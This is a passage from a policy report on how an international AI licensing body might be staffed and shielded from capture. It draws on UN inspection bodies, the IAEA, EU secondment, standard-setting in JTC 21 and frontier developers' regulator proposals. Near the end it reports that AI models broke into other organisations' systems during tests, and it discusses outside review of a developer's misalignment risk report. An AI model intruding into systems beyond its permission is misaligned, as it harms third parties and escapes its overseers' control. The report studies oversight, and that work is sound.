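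The staffing plan for the new body, UNMOVIC, which the United Nations (2000) published the following April, made most of the staff UN employees. The UN Charter forbids such employees to seek or take instructions from any government. Specialists on call for inspections had to complete UNMOVIC's training and worked under UN contracts. UNMOVIC could still accept experts free of charge, but only in special circumstances and with its chairman's express approval. Governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but could not expect any in return.

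Because of the change, UNMOVIC lost much of the knowledge held by its predecessor, UNSCOM. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left by April 2000, and the rest had to compete for the new jobs. Negotiators had removed wording from the resolution that would have expressly allowed UNMOVIC to hire them. The Arms Control Association reported worries that, without UNSCOM's institutional memory, new inspectors would be worse at spotting discrepancies in Iraq's declarations.

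According to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*, the commission received a small portion of the income from Iraq's oil exports. It could therefore pay its own staff, and did not have to ask governments for higher dues when it stopped accepting their free staff. An AI body would have to find the money elsewhere, perhaps from the levy on computing power.

When UNMOVIC entered Iraq in November 2002, it carried out 731 inspections in less than four months and found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its banned weapons programmes. This finding was very unwelcome to the United States, its most powerful member, which was preparing to invade on the opposite assumption. American investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion either. The staffing rules don't fully explain UNMOVIC's performance, because it also had a stubborn chairman in Hans Blix, but the case suggests that a body can give up most of its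 borrowed staff and still do difficult technical work. UNMOVIC had nearly three years to prepare, which an AI body might not get.

### The officers that peacekeeping gave up

UN peacekeeping had a similar dispute, though it did not involve spying. As missions multiplied in the early 1990s, UN headquarters filled staffing gaps with "gratis personnel", mostly military officers whose governments kept paying them. Developing countries objected because poor governments could rarely afford to keep an officer in New York. Rich countries therefore got many of the mission-planning posts, while poorer countries supplied many of the troops. Some rich governments also had doubts. According to a UN record, Japan's delegate asked how the growing practice affected the organisation's international character and the geographical balance of its staff.

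On 15 September 1997 the UN General Assembly decided, without a vote, to phase out most staff on loan. According to the United Nations (1997), it made exceptions only for expertise the UN lacked and for urgent help with new or expanded missions until members approved money for regular staff. Tanzania spoke for the Group of 77, the main alliance of developing countries, and China.

The officers lent for free had left by early 1999, and the paid posts to replace them were slow to come. In August 2000 a panel under the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi found just 32 military officers at headquarters to plan and guide operations with 27,000 troops. The phase-out was only part of the problem, because new missions in Kosovo, East Timor and Sierra Leone had added to the strain. The Assembly then approved more paid posts, but it would have done better to approve them before the lent officers left.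 An AI body that plans to end its loans should approve paid replacements first.

The phase-out of gratis personnel did not end national control over UN peacekeeping either. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments* cites a General Assembly rule that, in general, no one should succeed a fellow national in a senior UN post. Yet the peacekeeping department's head in November 1997, Bernard Miyet, was French (United Nations, 1997), and so were the next four. Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) describes similar monopolies in other departments.

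### Cost-free experts in Vienna, national experts in Brussels

The IAEA still accepts government-funded staff, whom it calls cost-free experts. They bring skills that the Agency lacks or can't finance from its regular budget, and stay for one to seven years. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, counted 35 of them in the Agency's safeguards work in 2022, along with 24 junior professional officers, whom governments usually fund for two years.

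The United States has used this route longest. Stern and Pepper (2013), in *Building an Effective Nonproliferation Program*, put the American total since 1977 at 188 cost-free experts and 25 junior officers, who had worked a combined 688 years, or an average of about 19 people at any time. Three of the experts were engineers who helped develop the Agency's system for remotely monitoring other countries' nuclear sites. Nothing suggests that they designed it badly or hid anything in it, but after UNSCOM a suspicious government would be bound to ask whether they had.

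The Agency has limited the risk by using this money for jobs other than inspector. It also sets the tasks itself before asking governments for help, but it has to ask whichever governments have the skills. In 2022 the United States was supporting 105 of the Agency's 410 safeguards tasks, while China was supporting three.

Outsiders can see much more about the IAEA's regular staff than about its borrowed staff. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) gives the nationality and grade of all 1,136 professionals in regular posts. The United States had 98, France 69, Austria 62, the United Kingdom 61, Italy and Russia 44 each, and China 39. Austria's number is probably high in large part because the Agency has its headquarters in Vienna, which matters when governments bid to host an AI body. China had 3.4% of the professionals although it pays about a fifth of the dues, and 72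 of the 180 member states had none. The report does not break down cost-free experts by nationality, and general information about them is on a portal for member states. An AI body should publish the lender, task and end date of every loan, which would cost it almost nothing.

The European Commission borrows staff from national governments as "seconded national experts". Under its 2008 rules, a loan normally lasts from six months to four years. The home employer keeps paying the salary, and the Commission usually adds a daily allowance. The experts must follow only the Commission's instructions and normally cannot represent it on their own. For-profit companies may not lend staff this way, though universities and non-profit research organisations sometimes can. The same rules apply to the EU AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the AI Act, because it is part of the Commission.

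Jarle Trondal, Caspar van den Berg and Semin Suvarierol surveyed these experts for *The Compound Machinery of Government* (2008) and found that they behaved mostly like other Commission officials and were more loyal to their department and profession than to their home government. People seldom admit to divided loyalties in a survey, but the result is plausible for routine work. It is less reassuring about the rare cases that matter a great deal to the government or company that lent the expert, the kind in which Stone found American influence at the IMF.

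### Whether nationality changes decisions

*Who Runs the International System?* (Paul Novosad and Eric Werker, 2019) traces the nationality of the people in about 80 of the most senior UN Secretariat posts each year from 1947 to 2007. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand held 41% of the posts in 1965 and 45% in 2005, while their share of the world's population fell from 18% to 13%. China averaged about 1% of the posts over the whole period.

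Military and economic power explain only part of this. Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland had the highest number of senior posts relative to population. The most reliable predictor of a country's share was its investment in diplomacy. When its share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point, its share of senior posts rose by about 0.6 to 0.7 points. Governments could therefore build influence over an AI secretariat gradually, even if they had no data centres. *Behind closed doors* (2024), which draws on interviews with UN officials, reports that governments pursue such influence by using their financial contributions, cultivating networks and grooming candidates through schools and other institutions.

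*Control, soft information, and the politics of international organizations staffing* (Parizek, 2017) argues that powerful states seek posts to control organisations, but that too many of their nationals leave an organisation short of legitimacy and local knowledge. *The Increasing Representativeness of International Organizations’ Secretariats* (Parizek and Stephen, 2021) found that staff across the UN system became more representative between 1997 and 2015.

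All these studies measure who gets the jobs, not what people do in them. *Towards the Greater Good?* (Gehring and Schneider, 2018) came closer to measuring influence by examining how the EU divides its farm spending. A country's share of the whole EU budget rose by about one percentage point, worth some €850 million a year, when one of its nationals was the commissioner for agriculture. This bias existed even though commissioners swear to be independent, are paid by the EU and are not on loan from anyone.

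Employing a country's nationals can also make an organisation better informed about that country. Roberts (2025), in *Geographic Representation and Information Capacity in International Organizations*, found that the European Commission's economic forecasts for a member state became more accurate when more of that state's nationals worked in the department responsible. An AI inspectorate without Chinese staff would probably misread Chinese companies' documents and miss things a local engineer would notice. It would then be more likely to wrongly approve or reject Chinese applications.

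### Between AI companies and their regulators

Most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, came from Google DeepMind. People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up the UK institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year.

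In December 2025 the US government launched Tech Force, a plan to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for two years. Partner companies, including Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, can send managers on leave to take part and have agreed to consider participants for jobs afterwards. A licensing body that copied this plan would get good engineers quickly, but some of them would be judging companies they would later work for.

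Evidence from other regulators is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later left for private practice had generally been tougher, probably because winning cases showed their skill. An AI licensing body would employ people in both positions. Evaluators get noticed by breaking a model's safeguards, so the hope of a company job might make them test more strictly. The official who signs the licence is more like a patent examiner and has little to gain from refusing a future employer.

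Existing conflict-of-interest rules cover much of the problem, though they were not written with AI in mind. US federal employees should normally stay out of matters involving a company they left within the past year, and a criminal law bars them from decisions that affect their own finances. After leaving government, they may never represent a company before it on a specific matter they worked on, though they may still advise the company behind the scenes. EU officials must report any new job for two years after leaving, and their institution can forbid one that conflicts with its interests. Senior EU officials may not lobby their former colleagues for a year after leaving.

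Staff shareholdings are a harder problem in AI than in most industries. An engineer who joins the body from a private company may own stock worth many times the new salary and be unable to sell it quickly. Requiring immediate sale would exclude some of the best candidates. The body could let them keep the stock for a fixed period, as long as they did no work on that company or its direct competitors, but this would rule out much of the work it hired them to do.

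### What the safeguards cost in skill

If the licensing body itself paid everyone who works for it, lenders would no longer control staff salaries and promotions. In the earlier example, the body had €40 million a year for model evaluation. If it had 60 evaluators and half were on loan, replacing those 30 at a full cost of €200,000 each would take €6 million, or 15% of that budget. The body could afford this, but it might not be able to recruit enough people, especially people with security clearances. It should therefore allow a few loans under UNMOVIC's conditions, but none from licensees. It should also ban lenders from topping up salaries or taking a share of them.

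Rules on who may work on a case exclude more expertise than any other rules. Suppose an American company applies for a licence. Of the 60 evaluators, 24 are American and 15, including nine of the Americans, used to work for the company. Only 12 evaluators can run the hardest tests. Seven of them are American and five, including three of the Americans, used to work for the company.

| Evaluators barred from the case | Evaluators left | Specialists left |
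|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 12 |
| The applicant's former employees | 45 | 7 |
| Nationals of its home state | 36 | 5 |
| Both groups | 30 | 3 |
| Both groups, and 12 others from competing companies, including 2 specialists | 18 | 1 |

With every rule in force, the body still has 18 evaluators, but its hardest tests depend on one person. A company or government would need to influence only that person, and no colleague could check the result.

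The rule on former employers is justified, at least for two or three years after someone leaves. A ban based on nationality is harder to justify, because a French engineer who spent ten years at an American company may be closer to it than an American professor who never worked there. A better rule would let nationals of the applicant's home state join the tests but not lead them, and have someone from another state repeat the most important ones. This would take more staff time, but it would exclude only specialists with a recent tie to the company.

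A cap on each nationality's share of the staff would prevent one state from dominating the whole office. Under a 15% cap, the body could employ only nine Americans instead of 24, and it would struggle to replace the other 15 in its first years. A cap that fell from 40% to 20% over a decade would do less harm. But the body should not let an inspected state accept or reject inspectors by nationality. In 2023 Iran withdrew its permission for several IAEA inspectors, and the Agency's head said this removed about a third of the Agency's core group of most experienced inspectors there.

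A waiting period before joining a licensee works better in AI than in slower industries, because technical secrets lose their value quickly. After a year, much of what an evaluator knows about one company's training methods may be out of date. But a year outside the field is also a burden for the evaluator, and good candidates might not apply if it were unpaid. If 15 evaluators left every year, paying each of them €150,000 to wait would cost the body €2.25 million a year. The waiting period should also apply to people on loan from governments, or they could return directly to an agency that helps a national developer.

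Information barriers limit what staff on loan can take back to their employers. An evaluator assigned to one company would have no access to another's files, and the body would log every document that people opened. But these barriers would also keep evaluators from comparing companies, and someone who has tested five companies' models is more likely to notice when a sixth is hiding its abilities. A small permanent team could see all the results, if it excluded staff on loan and its members accepted the longest waiting period.

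Training people from under-represented states is the only one of these safeguards that adds to the supply of skilled staff rather than drawing on it. Sixteen states, most of them rich, have arrangements to provide the IAEA's junior officers, so that programme mainly helps countries that already have experts. An AI body should instead pay for the training from its dues and choose the trainees itself. Arias, Carnegie and Clark (2026) argue in *Politicizing the Global Bureaucracy* that populist leaders prefer political appointees to experts, so a populist government that could nominate trainees would be tempted to pick loyalists.

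Twenty trainees at €100,000 each would cost €2 million a year, and they might need two or three years before they could lead a test. Companies would also try to hire them as soon as they became skilled. A contract requiring a few years' service in return for the training would help, although a company that wanted someone badly enough could pay the penalty for leaving early.

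## Companies that write the rules they must follow

A developer that is barred from lending evaluators to an AI licensing body can still send engineers to the committee that writes the body's tests. Legislators and diplomats don't know how to measure what a model can do, so they usually leave the technical details to such committees. Developers know more about this than anyone else, but they also have the most to gain from an easy test.

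### From a legal duty to a pass mark

Suppose a treaty prohibits licensed models from giving serious help to someone planning a cyberattack. Evaluators can't test for that until somebody decides which tasks stand in for a cyberattack, whether to switch off the model's safeguards, how many tries to allow, and what score is too high. These technical choices can determine who gets a licence.

In a hypothetical test of 100 hacking tasks, Model A always solves the same 20 and never solves the others. Model B has a 5% chance of solving any task each time it tries. If the committee allows one try per task and sets the limit at 10%, A fails with 20% and B passes with about 5%. If the committee instead allows ten tries and raises the limit to 30%, because extra tries can only increase a score, A still scores 20% and gets its licence. B now has a 40% chance of solving each task at least once, so it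 will very probably fail.

Both rules are reasonable. Allowing ten tries is more realistic if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and allowing one is more realistic if a failed attack raises the alarm. An engineer from B's developer could argue in good faith for a single try, and nobody else on the committee could easily tell whether the company's interest had influenced the argument.

Whether the licensing body tests models with or without their safeguards affects developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, but not from one that stays on its developer's computers. The most sensible rule is to test each model in the most dangerous form that users could obtain. That rule would also make licences harder for open developers to get, which gives their closed competitors a commercial reason to support it.

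A committee can also avoid setting a pass mark by writing rules about procedure, such as a list of steps for finding and reducing bias. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory for *Bias baked in* that a company can complete every required step and still cause the harm the rules are meant to prevent. Companies like such rules best when they already follow the steps.

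### The European route from law to standard

The EU's AI Act leaves many of these decisions to European technical standards, known as harmonised standards. For example, the Act requires the remaining risk from a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, to be "acceptable", but doesn't specify how much risk that is. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, those who follow it are legally presumed to comply.

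In May 2023, before the Act was law, the Commission formally asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. It amended the request in 2025. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, which appoint experts to JTC 21, a joint committee on AI. The experts draft the text in working groups. CEN and CENELEC then open the draft to public comment, and the national bodies vote on it.

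After the vote, the European Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request, and cites it if it satisfies both. Member states and the European Parliament can object later, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. Companies may ignore a cited standard, but they must then prove compliance some other way, so most will probably follow it.

JTC 21's standards cover high-risk systems, not frontier models. For frontier models, the Act relies on a code of practice drafted by independent chairs, including Yoshua Bengio. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, model developers got workshops with the chairs that other groups could not attend. The developers had better access than anyone else, but they did not write the code, so this process is a better example for a licensing body to follow than JTC 21's.

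### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, compiled its own in January 2025. It searched LinkedIn for people who said they were involved, and added some named in other people's posts and a few found through conference profiles. Of the 143 people it identified, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

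The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies could be between 39%, if none of the missing 57 worked for them, and 68%, if all of them did. Consultants looking for clients have more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership, which could bias the list, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such a bias.

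According to the Commission, however, a March 2025 questionnaire within JTC 21 found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Consultants could explain the difference. If all 24 consultants in the January count had called themselves independent, the share of experts who did not come from companies would have risen from 45% to 62%. Whether industry has a majority may therefore depend on who pays the consultants, which they do not have to reveal.

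Headcounts also don't show how the work gets done. An officer on one national AI committee said that about 20 people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. Large companies can join the national body of every country where they have a branch. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made the same point and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a delegation's leader has to present the position its national committee agreed on.

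Other groups have some influence but no vote on the final text. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness.

Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In a letter published as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and challenged its earlier claim that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail, and in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

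In its reply, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process and approve the result, but did not accept that it could rewrite the technical content. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 but have no votes and do no drafting. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with the level of detail in the requirements. The Commission will also do the final review itself, whereas for earlier standards it used the consultancy Ernst & Young, which has staff on JTC 21.

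The Commission's reply was weaker on transparency. It said it held no record of whom the experts worked for, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed them. It also argued that the public has no right to see drafts and minutes because they are not yet law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. That may be a sound reading of EU law, but it makes a rule's origins hardest for the public to see while the rule is still easy to change.

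### Why early participants win

Most international product standards come from two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli explained in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that the most successful companies in global standard-setting are usually those that hear about a proposal early and arrive with an agreed position. By the time a draft exists, other members have adapted to it and resist large changes. Latecomers then have to redesign their products or lose sales.

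Büthe and Mattli argued that national institutions determine which companies get involved early in setting international standards. European countries typically have one main standards body, which passes on news from ISO and collects a single national view. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, so American companies often heard the news late and disagreed with each other in public. In accounting, the United States had a single strong standard-setter while Europe's arrangements were more fragmented, and the Americans had the advantage. This reversal is good evidence for the theory because it makes the results harder to attribute to American or European power in general.

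The largest American technology companies have since got around the disadvantage by joining the European national bodies through their branches and by writing the ISO and IEC drafts from which JTC 21 often starts. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled international ones. Six out of seven of the editors it could identify for the international texts worked for companies.

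The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, shows how far this advantage goes. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. An expert who sat on both JTC 21 and the international committee described a big push from American technology companies to adopt 42001 for the AI Act. But the standard defined risk as risk to the organisation, not to people's health, safety and rights. The expert said nobody on the international committee had challenged this definition until it came up in JTC 21.

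The Commission ruled that 42001 was unsuitable, so the companies did not get the rule they wanted. They may still have gained from the dispute, which delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that companies wanted such delays, but they offered no proof, and the uncertainty could just as well harm a company trying to plan its products.

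### The companies' plans for their own regulator

Standards committees work under laws that others have passed. Companies can have more influence earlier, when governments are still deciding what kind of regulator to create. In June and July 2026, the leaders of three frontier developers each made a public proposal.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* for an American standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which US brokers fund and the government oversees. He wanted it to start within months. Mark Thomas had proposed a FINRA for AI in April, and Google adopted the idea in June, according to Thomas (2026).

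OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) instead proposes building up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office. A month later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also proposed a US-led international forum. It would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

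Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, preferred the model of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asked for compulsory testing and a government power to block releases. Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a framework published the same month.

| | Hassabis | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The new body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | CAISI, plus private assessors it certifies | Private evaluators at first, ideally a government agency later |
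| Who pays | Mostly the industry | Congress pays for CAISI; developers hire their own auditors | Government or pooled money, to keep evaluators independent of any one developer |
| Who staffs it | Technical experts at competitive pay | Government staff, some on temporary tours from the industry | Evaluators who certify their independence |
| Who governs | A board that includes independent experts, under federal oversight | A senior Cabinet official | A government agency, with review by the courts |
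| Power to block a release | Only after a voluntary phase | None | Yes, in several possible forms |

Hassabis would let developers help write the first tests, until the body can write its own secret tests. If Büthe and Mattli are right, the first versions will be hard to replace. Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that most of the board should be independent, alongside members from industry, government and the open-source community. But a formally independent board can still lose its independence. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry ones, yet critics still worry that the public members' own conflicts of interest shift the board's priorities. They also compare industry funding to the fees that credit-rating agencies took from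 the issuers they rated before the 2008 financial crisis.

A more obvious flaw in OpenAI's plan is that the developer may release the model without penalty if CAISI misses its deadline. If CAISI could evaluate 12 models a year and had 20 to test, eight would be released untested, and Congress could cause such a shortfall by underfunding the office. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) also objected that the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Even if CAISI finished an evaluation, it could not use the result to stop a release. The FDA's experience suggests that deadlines make regulators rush, but a drug is not approved automatically when the FDA misses one.

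Anthropic's framework takes the choice of evaluator more seriously. It warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. But one of its options for restraining the agency would create a new weakness by preventing the agency from acting on its own view of a model's risk. The agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant danger. If an evaluator was too lenient, the agency would have to show that the evaluator was biased, unqualified, or short of time or access.

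Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace across the industry. Government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing, and the government could block training and internal use as well as releases, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The embedded evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the access that employees have, an arrangement that resembles secondment in reverse.

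By July the Trump administration was considering a regulator like FINRA, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials circulated a draft order to create one, but the order then stalled.

### The charge that the rules would shut out competitors

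Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) voiced the suspicion that the three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. If compliance cost $30 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $30 billion and 5% for one earning $600 million.

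The companies' main reply is that small developers would be exempt. Anthropic's rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them the burden.

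A start-up would usually lose the exemption at about the time it became a serious competitor, because frontier training runs cost so much that it would have crossed Anthropic's spending threshold by then. Its models could also become dangerous at roughly that point, so the threshold fits both an honest safety policy and a plan to hold back rivals, and nobody can infer the companies' motives from it alone.

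Another reply is that the rules would restrict the leading companies most. Amodei argues that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, since a single company that defects can endanger the public. Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model from November to January and now waits 14 days before using a new model for research on more capable ones. The company gives something up by taking these steps, which counts in its favour. But it can reverse them at any time, and a delay hurts a company with a lead less than it hurts one trying to catch up.

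The details of a speed limit on AI development would decide which companies it helps. Suppose one developer's models score 100 on a capability index and another's score 80. If the rule lets each improve by 10% a year, they reach 110 and 88 after one year, and the leader's advantage grows from 20 points to 22. If the rule instead sets a ceiling of 110 for everyone, the second developer can catch up. Both rules would slow the frontier equally, so a licensing body should ask any company that prefers the first rule to explain why.

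Foreign competitors may have the most to fear from an international licensing body. Axios found that all three leaders wanted the United States to set the terms. Amodei would combine domestic rules with strong controls on chip exports to China. Altman's forum would use access to frontier models and markets to make countries comply. Even if every safety test were fair, a Chinese developer could reasonably see this as one state and its companies agreeing on who may compete.

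The three companies' plans are only public proposals, so they do not yet amount to capture. They also differ on whether the regulator could refuse a license, which is the point that matters most to a licensee. If the companies had agreed on a scheme to protect themselves, they would probably have agreed on that point.

Two years earlier, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) and found a different worry. The experts mainly feared that companies would bring about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Among the ways companies could do this, 15 experts mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence on academics, for instance through research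 money, and nine mentioned control over information. Seven mentioned the industry's prestige among officials, and seven mentioned its influence on the media.

These numbers reflect what a small group of American specialists noticed in 2024, not how well each method worked. The list of methods has held up better than the fears about outcomes, because a company could use all of them to get strict rules as easily as weak ones.

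### Telling presence from control

The number of engineers a company has on a committee may not reflect its influence, since one engineer may change a key provision while half a committee may change nothing. To show that participation altered a rule, an investigator would need the drafts from before and after the company's comment, the reasons the committee gave, and the alternatives it rejected. It would also help to know whether the company's own model would have passed under the earlier draft.

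Suppose the committee changed the hacking test from one try to ten after a comment from A's developer. A would have failed the old test but passes the new one, so the company had a motive to seek the change and benefited from it. But if independent security researchers had asked for ten tries a month earlier, the company may have had no effect. The case that the company influenced the rule would be much stronger if the researchers had opposed the change, the committee had given no reason for it, and the same thing had happened with several other rules.

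American regulators publish their draft rules and the comments they receive, so researchers can look for such patterns. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared more than 30 rules with almost 1,700 comments. They found that business comments influenced the final rules and other groups' comments did not. Businesses had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments. Companies may have made better arguments, but that is unlikely to explain the whole result.

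Nobody outside JTC 21 can do the same study there, because its working documents are confidential. The available evidence shows that companies had many participants and a strong position in writing the first drafts. It does not show that they controlled the result, and they lost on 42001. Even complete records would miss some influence, because the drafts would not include tests that nobody dared to propose.

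### What would protect the committee

The usual remedy is balanced membership. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends adding governments and civil society to the companies' standard-setting process, and Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. Balanced membership does little if all five people who write the text work for companies, so an AI licensing body should balance the drafting group first. It should also bar licensees' employees from editing the tests their employers must pass, and count all of a company's subsidiaries as one member. Drafting would be slower and the drafters might know less about the latest models, but company engineers could still comment and point out mistakes.

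Disclosure has far fewer drawbacks. Every member should publicly name their employer, and consultants should also name any licensee or government that pays for their work on the standard. The Commission rejected a suggestion to apply the rules for its own expert groups, because those rules ban conflicts of interest and would exclude the companies that make AI systems. That is a good argument against the ban, but not against disclosure, which excludes nobody. Some consultants would leave rather than name their clients, and the committee would lose their expertise as well as their hidden conflicts of interest.

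Paying public-interest experts would help them catch up with more experienced participants, which disclosure alone does not do. A non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to documents, while some other participants had been setting standards for 20 years. The EU gives its four accredited groups a combined average of about €4.2 million a year for work on standards of every kind. An AI licensing body could pay ten full-time experts €200,000 each for €2 million, less than 2% of the €120 million budget in the earlier example. It should give them contracts of several years so that they are there when the first draft appears.

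The money for writing tests should also be separate from the money for running them. Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but keep industry money out of the process that defines "safe". This separation is sensible but imperfect, because whoever builds the equipment also influences what it can measure.

Publishing drafts would help outsiders only if it happened early. Europe has a public comment stage, but it comes after the working groups have settled most of the text. An AI body should publish the first draft, every comment with its author's name, and a short reason for each change. The commercial objection from CEN and CENELEC would not apply, because the body would not need to sell its standards. It would have to keep the test questions secret, but it could still publish the number of tries and the pass mark.

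Keeping rules secret favours whoever sees them early. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes how the White House showed an unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models mainly to large companies and largely left out open-source developers. Even if the companies changed nothing in the framework, they had more time to prepare for it than developers who hadn't seen it.

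The most important safeguard is a public authority that can write the rules itself. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (Steele, 2026) makes a similar argument from finance, that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The AI Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate. But in its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to use them at that stage, even though it was worried about delays. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate, and might issue guidance in the meantime.

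The power to reject a bad draft is less useful without a replacement ready, as the year lost over 42001 suggests. If developers can release models freely until the committee finishes, those that dislike the coming rule benefit from delay. An AI licensing body could give companies a reason to finish quickly by having its own staff write a strict temporary test, which would apply until the committee agreed on something better. The temporary test might well be crude and block some safe models, and leading states would try to influence the staff who wrote it, so it should expire after a year or two unless the members renew it.

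## Companies that hold the evidence on their own systems

Even if an AI licensing body writes its own tests, the developer has the model, the records of its training and the engineers who know its weaknesses. The body must therefore judge the developer mainly on evidence that the developer holds and selects, and may be able to keep from the public. This information dependence lets a developer influence its own licence even if it has no vote, no board seat and nobody on a standards committee.

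### What a licence decision needs

| Evidence | What it would show | Who holds it | How the holder could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | What it can do, with and without safeguards | The developer, and any evaluators it lets in | Allowing only a few hours of testing, or only with safeguards on |
| Training records | How much computing power and what data went in, and which behaviour the training rewarded | The developer; a cloud company may know the computing power | Withholding them as trade secrets |
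| Internal tests | Problems that staff saw before release | The developer | Submitting only the favourable results |
| Incident reports | How the model fails in practice | The developer, its customers and anyone it harms | Calling an incident minor, or not looking for any |

Governments hold some evidence too, such as classified results on whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A leading state could withhold these results from the licensing body, just as a company could.

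Who selects the evidence can matter more than how much of it an evaluator sees. Suppose a company has 1,000 logs of its model at work, and 20 of them show dangerous behaviour. An evaluator who draws 50 logs at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 20, and one who draws 200 has about a 99% chance. If the company picks the logs, the evaluator could read 900 and find none of the 20.

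Companies don't always know what their own records contain. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found the set in August while gathering material requested by METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

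### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in late 2026 is probably the best test so far of how much an outside evaluator can learn. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (behaving in ways their developer did not intend). The review was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had the right to cut parts of the review or stop its publication, but did neither.

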